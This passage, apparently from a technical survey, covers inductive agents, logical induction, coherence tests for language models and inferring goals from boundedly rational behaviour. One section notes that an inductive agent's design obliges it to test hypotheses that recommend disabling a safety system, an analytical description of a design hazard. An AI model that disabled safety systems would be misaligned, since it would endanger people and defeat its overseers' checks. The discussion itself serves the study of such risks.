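Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this works in general, provided the agent considers every efficiently computable hypothesis. If some option always guarantees a reward, and an efficient program can identify the option and the amount, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that amount, so it avoids sure losses in the long run. The same holds for a lottery whose average reward an efficient program can calculate. When all the options are such lotteries, the agent learns to choose the one with the highest expected reward, so maximising expected utility is a result of learning rather than an assumption. The result also covers rewards that are fixed in advance but that the agent can't predict, like the digits of π.

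The theory also handles problems in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program takes the first option and 0 otherwise. A logically omniscient agent knows what it will choose. If it will take the first option, the second is worth 1, so it should take the second. If it will take the second, that option is worth 0, so it should take the first. An inductive agent finds that it gets 0 whenever it takes the second option, and settles on the first.

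Games involve the same kind of circularity, because each player's best choice depends on what the others expect. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a result showing that many outcomes of a game are possible. For any pattern of play that gives each player more on average than it could guarantee itself with a fixed move, some pair of inductive agents will settle arbitrarily close to that pattern.

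In the prisoner's dilemma from the last section, defecting guarantees a player at least 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 3, so two inductive agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time. They can do this even though each aims only at its reward in the current round, so they aren't cooperating to avoid later punishment. (Dividing the payoffs by 5 brings them into the required range.)

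In the proof, both agents estimate 2 in every round and cooperate in nine rounds out of ten. This earns them at least 2.7 on average, so their estimates aren't too high. In the remaining rounds, they test hypotheses that promise more than 2, with one agent following the hypothesis while the other defects. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 5, the payoff for defecting alone, yields only 1, so the agent has grounds to reject it.

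That hypothesis would have delivered the reward it promised in the ordinary rounds, but the agents never test it there. Cooperation therefore depends on the two agents sharing a testing schedule, and the theorem doesn't show that agents built separately would find one. The theorem also allows much worse results, such as both agents defecting 90% of the time and averaging 1.2 each.

### Guarantees without a deadline

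Both theories describe only what happens eventually. A logical inductor would still be one if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and has poor bounds on how fast it learns. Critch and Krueger add that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a task will need.

Part of this problem is unsolvable, because no program can always calculate how far a logical inductor's current prices are from its final prices, which obey the laws of probability and give every theorem a price of $1. A program that could do this could also compute the final prices to any accuracy, which Mercier and colleagues prove is impossible. They consider probabilities useless in practice if a program reaches them only in the limit. Statisticians also rely on long-run results, but they usually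 know how fast the error shrinks.

A better algorithm could still learn faster on the questions that matter in practice. Suppose the thousandth hypothesis on the inductive agent's list can predict the digits of π perfectly, while Safe keeps bidding 0.6. The hypothesis has to save 0.6 before it can win a round. With the example allowance, this takes a number of rounds that is more than 260,000 digits long. If the allowance in round n were proportional to 1/√n instead, it would take about 90 billion rounds. But larger allowances also fund more failed tests. Over the first million rounds, all the hypotheses together would receive about 3,300 instead of 24, and this total limits how far the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards.

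An inductive agent must also compute more than the hypotheses it considers. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it would never test the hypothesis. The factor by which the agent must compute more can grow as slowly as the designer likes, but the agent then takes longer to add hypotheses to its list.

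At any moment, both kinds of agent may violate any of the standard rules. A logical inductor's prices can violate the laws of probability, and an inductive agent can choose in cycles while its hypotheses are poor. The inductive agent also isn't designed for dynamic consistency, since it compares rewards only within the current round. It would take a reward of 0.7 now over a reward of 0.6 now, even if this left it with nothing in every later round.

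### Guarantees for a limited set of bets

Some work from 2026 takes the opposite approach, with guarantees that hold immediately but cover fewer bets. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure how much an opponent can be certain of winning, per dollar staked, by betting at a model's stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to each possible remainder, 0, 1 and 2, when some large number is divided by 3. An opponent sells the model a bet on each remainder that pays 33 cents if it is correct. The opponent collects 40 cents in total and pays out on exactly one bet, for a certain profit of about 7 cents.

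Checking these claims two at a time would reveal nothing wrong, because two probabilities of 0.4 are compatible. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) extends this idea to a series of opponents, ranked by the largest group of statements each can check together, and proposes training language models against them. For a fixed group size, the number of groups grows polynomially with the number of statements, whereas checking all the statements together is NP-hard. The paper predicts that a model trained against groups of one size will stay consistent on new groups of that size but not on larger ones.

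*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) considers forecasts that change over time. If a model's current forecast differs by D from the forecast it expects to make after updating, an opponent betting against it can guarantee winning at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the model's wealth. For example, if a model now gives an event a 60% probability but expects to give it 35% on average after the next piece of evidence, D is 0.25 and the model could lose up to a fifth of its wealth.

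These methods don't replace logical induction, because they measure only consistency and rely on logical relationships that the tester already knows. A model can give a 90% probability to a distant digit of π being 7 and still pass, as long as it gives 10% to the digit not being 7. A logical inductor would eventually correct the 90% if the digits can't be predicted.

### When one test is too many

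An inductive agent must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's own estimate, including one that recommends disabling a safety system and predicts a reward of 1. The agent must still run these tests when its past results are good, and a single disaster hardly changes an average over infinitely many rounds. The theory also assumes that there is always another round, which isn't true after a fatal mistake.

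A designer can exclude dangerous options, or exclude the hypotheses that recommend them. The theorems then guarantee only that the agent does well relative to the remaining options and hypotheses. But the designer has to recognise the irreversible actions in advance, without the trial and error that the agent otherwise relies on. A logical inductor doesn't face this danger, because its traders bet only imaginary money, but something else has to decide how to act on its prices.

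## Fitting a model to behaviour

After choosing a model, a modeller still has to estimate its parameters from the agent's behaviour. If the agent maximises expected utility without mistakes, choosing A over B means that A has at least as high an expected utility. A boundedly rational agent may choose A because it wants A, or because it failed to notice that B was better. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and still misses it. The student probably underestimated the work, but an observer who assumes good planning has to conclude that the student didn't much want to meet the deadline.

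Computer scientists call the inference of goals from actions inverse reinforcement learning. Economists do something similar, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the standard versions of both assume the agent applies the softmax rule to the long-run value of each action.

For a bounded agent, the procedure has four steps:

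1. Write down a choice rule with the agent's limits as parameters, so that every combination of goals and limits gives each action a probability.
2. For each combination, multiply together the probabilities of the actions the agent actually took. The product is the likelihood.
3. Look for the goals and limits that together give the highest likelihood, or start from prior probabilities and use Bayes' rule to find how probable each combination is.
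4. Predict choices that played no part in the fitting, and compare the results with those of simpler models.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the number of parameters, because each combination of parameter values requires working out how an agent with those values would plan. Five parameters with ten possible values each give 100,000 planning problems.

### Discounting and changes of mind

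Most agents give less weight to rewards that come later. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward r that arrives after d days is worth r/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. With k = 1, a reward of 5 after one day is worth 2.5 and a reward of 9 after three days is worth 2.25, so the agent takes the 5. Ten days earlier, the same rewards are worth 5/12 = 0.42 and 9/14 = 0.64, so the agent prefers to wait for the 9. Its preference switches from the 9 to the 5 when the 5 is a day and a half away.

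Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same constant γ. Moving two rewards ten days further off multiplies both values by γ¹⁰, so the preference between them never reverses. No other form of discounting has this property. Behavioural scientists find that the hyperbolic formula fits the behaviour of people and animals better. Economists often use David Laibson's approximation, which applies one extra discount to every reward that isn't immediate. Benthall and Lujan (2026) note in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* that even sophisticated agents of this kind save less than time-consistent ones.

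Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a reward of 5 and a later reward of 9. It takes the 5 in all ten choices made one day before the 5 is due, and the 9 in all ten choices made eleven days before. A hyperbolic model with k = 1 and very little noise gives these choices a likelihood close to 1. An exponential model ranks the two rewards the same way at both distances, so it gives at least ten of the choices a probability of one half or less each. Its likelihood is therefore at most 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001.

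This calculation took for granted that the rewards are worth 5 and 9 to the agent. If the modeller has to estimate their worth too, a less impatient agent can look just like a more impatient one that values the larger reward more:

| k | Worth of the two rewards | Switches when they are two days apart | Switches when they are three days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 and 9 | 1.5 days before the smaller | 2.75 days before |
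| 2 | 5 and 10 | 1.5 days before the smaller | 2.5 days before |

If the rewards are two days apart, it is almost impossible to tell these agents apart by their switching point, however many choices they make. Offering the rewards three days apart makes it possible to distinguish them.

The modeller also needs to know how the agent handles its future choices. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives an example in which buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and enjoying the benefits one step after that has a reward of 30. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and delays counted in steps, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has paid, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1,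 so it would rather go home. A resolute agent exercises anyway, a naive one buys the membership and never uses it, and a sophisticated one doesn't buy it. An observer who assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent over time can explain the unused membership only as noise or as a sign that the agent enjoys buying memberships.

A hyperbolic agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms at any one moment, but they are not dynamically consistent. Planning takes more computation than with exponential discounting because the agent needs a separate value for each situation at each possible delay. The inconsistency can also lower performance. In experiments on Atari video games, *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) found that hyperbolic agents built to be time-consistent scored 15.73% higher on average than inconsistent ones, with a median gain of 8.02%.

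### Inferring goals from inconsistent agents

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) applied the procedure to an agent that walks across a grid to find somewhere to eat. The shortest path to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop, and another branch of the doughnut shop is closer to the start. A naive agent that prefers the café takes the shortest path but gives in when it gets close to the doughnuts. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

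The fitted parameters were how much the agent valued each restaurant, the discount constant k, the amount of softmax noise, the agent's beliefs about which restaurants were open, and its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). Each restaurant had an immediate reward and a delayed one, so doughnuts could tempt a nearby agent even if their total reward was low. When the agent walked past the nearer doughnut shop and ended up in the further one, the two main explanations left were that its choices were very noisy, or that it was naive and valued the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist them.

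Evans and colleagues then used three trips by one agent, which chose doughnuts twice and took the long route to the café once. Their model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café. A model that assumed consistency implied a preference for doughnuts, because the agent chose them more often and the model treated the café trip as noise.

Evans and colleagues also asked 50 people what the agent preferred, and 54% said the café. They take this as support for their model, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the answers are compatible with an even split. A single trip is even more ambiguous. When the agent might have had false beliefs, both the people and the model rated temptation below other explanations, such as the agent not knowing that the nearer doughnut shop was open.

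### Estimating how far an agent searches

The softmax rule makes an action's probability depend on how good the action is, and not on how hard that is to find out. It therefore can't explain an agent that finds the best exit in a simple maze but misses it in a complicated one with an equally short route. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, replace the noise with a limit on how long the agent's planning algorithm runs. Nobody observes this budget, so the likelihood of an action a in situation s averages over the possibilities:

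P(a | s) = Σ P(budget) × P(a | s, goals, budget), summed over all budgets

If an agent looks two steps ahead 70% of the time and five steps ahead otherwise, and turns left with probability 0.9 after the short search and 0.2 after the long one, it turns left 69% of the time. The method is practical for anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point, because a single run to the largest budget also produces the answers for all the smaller ones.

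They tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | What the budget limits | Accuracy with fitted budgets | Accuracy of the rival model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | Steps of lookahead | 44% | 20% |
| Colour game, players grouped by skill | Rounds of reasoning about the other player | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colour game, rounds grouped by difficulty | Same | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Positions searched | 44.17% | 43.77% |

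The large gain in the mazes comes from artificial agents that Jacob and colleagues built to follow their own model, so it shows only that the fitting works when the model is right. The other two tasks used human data. In the colour game, one player describes one of three colours so that a partner can pick it out. Fitting budgets there made almost no difference or slightly worsened the predictions. In chess, the gain was small over a rival model that fitted how far players trust their search over their first instinct.

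In chess, the estimated budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. A real limit on computation should rise when players have more time. In the colour game, the weakest players appeared to use words literally, while stronger ones sometimes also considered how their partner would interpret them.

Later work applies the same approach to other limits. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated a driver that attends unequally to ice, cones and parked cars. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning couldn't reproduce how it drove, even after fitting its rewards, noise and discount rate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) estimates both an agent's goals and the penalty it incurs for gathering information. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025)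 assumes a boundedly rational planner to infer what a robot should do from a few demonstrations. It describes each possible intention as a short program, which can include subgoals and their order. These methods all treat the agent's way of choosing as fixed, whereas *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still improving, whose early actions reveal less about its goals than its later ones.

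### Three explanations for every action

All these methods assume a particular choice rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer who assumes no such rule can learn nothing about the agent's goals.

Take an agent that always uses the stairs and never the lift. At least three explanations fit:

- It gets a reward for using the stairs and acts to maximise its reward.
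- It gets a penalty for using the stairs and acts to minimise its reward.
- It has no goal and uses the stairs out of fixed habit.

The same construction works for any behaviour. The three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation, so neither more observations nor a test on held-out choices can distinguish them. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to help the agent. A helper who believes the first explanation should point out the stairs, while one who believes the second should send the agent to the lift. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever a helper does, some goal that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

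Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goal and the way of planning, and argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has the goal and the way of planning can compute the behaviour by running one on the other. A program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour.
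2. Each of the three explanations adds only a few lines to a program for the behaviour, so all three are close to the shortest possible.
3. A sensible account of a person has to include the strength of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. It is probably longer.
4. Even the sensible account has a twin in which the person has the opposite goal and pursues it as badly as possible. The twin takes only a couple of extra minus signs.

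The third step is an argument rather than a proof. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could invent a language in which the right answer has the shortest code. Measuring simplicity by a program's running time as well as its length still doesn't single out the right answer.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observing behaviour, for example about which goals are likely and what counts as a reasonable attempt to reach them. A modeller has to supply such assumptions too.

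Looking inside the agent may help. In another of their examples, Alice holds strong cards at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that his cards are better. Her program would show which explanation is right, since the first relies on her cards and the second on Bob's behaviour. Inspection should be easier with software than with people, but only if the modeller knows what the variables represent, and those in a neural network are unlabelled.

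Once a modeller has assumed a family of choice rules, richer data can help show which rule fits the agent, as in the example of the rewards three days apart. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) chooses the test environments that should reveal most about an agent's planning limits. An agent's biases, if known, can make its goals easier to infer than a rational agent's. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a hole. A rational agent stays away from both, so its behaviour doesn't show which it prefers, but an overoptimistic agent risks the hole and heads for the one it values more.

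Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of specifying them. They assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks, and added one of two further assumptions: either the observer already knows the agent's goals on some of the tasks, or the agent is close to optimal. They then trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning and worked backwards from it to the goals. Their test used 8,000 demonstrations on small grids from each of twelve simulated agents. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner collects when it pursues the inferred goals:

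| Simulated agent | Observer assumes it is optimal | Observer assumes softmax | Observer learns its planning from tasks with known goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% |
| Naive hyperbolic | 86% | 74% | 91% |
| Softmax | 9% | 91% | 91% |
| Naive hyperbolic with softmax noise | 53% | 77% | 99% |
| Average of all twelve | 67% | 80% | 90% |

When the goals were unknown, learning that started from a network trained to plan optimally scored about 86% on average. Without that starting point it scored about 3%, as one would expect from the impossibility result.

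Shah and colleagues were still disappointed, because the neural network planned imprecisely. An exact planning algorithm scored 98% for the optimal agent, and they concluded that the loss from imprecise planning outweighs the benefit of learning the biases. Their full results support learning more than that conclusion suggests, because the exact algorithm scored only 9% for the softmax agent and 72% on average, well below the learned planners. However, all the agents were simulated, and real people may well have different biases on different tasks.

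### When the choice rule is wrong

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) calculated how wrong an observer's inferred reward can be when the observer assumes a mistaken choice rule. They measure the error on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the agent follows the softmax rule, a wrong value of β causes no error on this scale. But if the observer's discount rate is even slightly wrong, the error can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, which they consider very large.

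Very different rewards can produce the same behaviour at one discount rate but not at another. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9 and considers adding a reward of 900 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. The additions cancel, because 900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0, so the agent's behaviour cannot rule them out. But if the agent's true γ is 0.91, they add up to −10 per visit. A helper who planned for the agent with the inferred reward and the true γ would therefore keep the agent out of the room, even if the room contained something the agent valued at 5. With larger additions, a smaller error in γ has the same effect.

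Mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes are equally dangerous, and an agent's behaviour doesn't fully reveal its beliefs about this. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how this uncertainty limits predictions of the agent's behaviour in new situations.

These are worst cases, and Shah and colleagues' results suggest that the harm from assuming the wrong model varies widely in practice. When they treated a naive hyperbolic agent as optimal, the score was almost as good as for a truly optimal agent, but treating a softmax agent as optimal gave very poor results. Skalse and Abate suggest limiting which rewards the observer considers, though the true reward must be among those that remain. Evans and colleagues did something like this by attaching rewards to restaurants rather than to every possible step.

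Even the right choice rule may not be enough to help an agent. In their paper on discounting, Skalse and Abate proved that unlimited observations of a hyperbolic agent can leave its rewards too uncertain to determine what a consistent agent with the same rewards should do. An observer who knows how the agent discounts could predict its behaviour perfectly in the environment where it was observed and still not know whether to encourage it to go to the gym.
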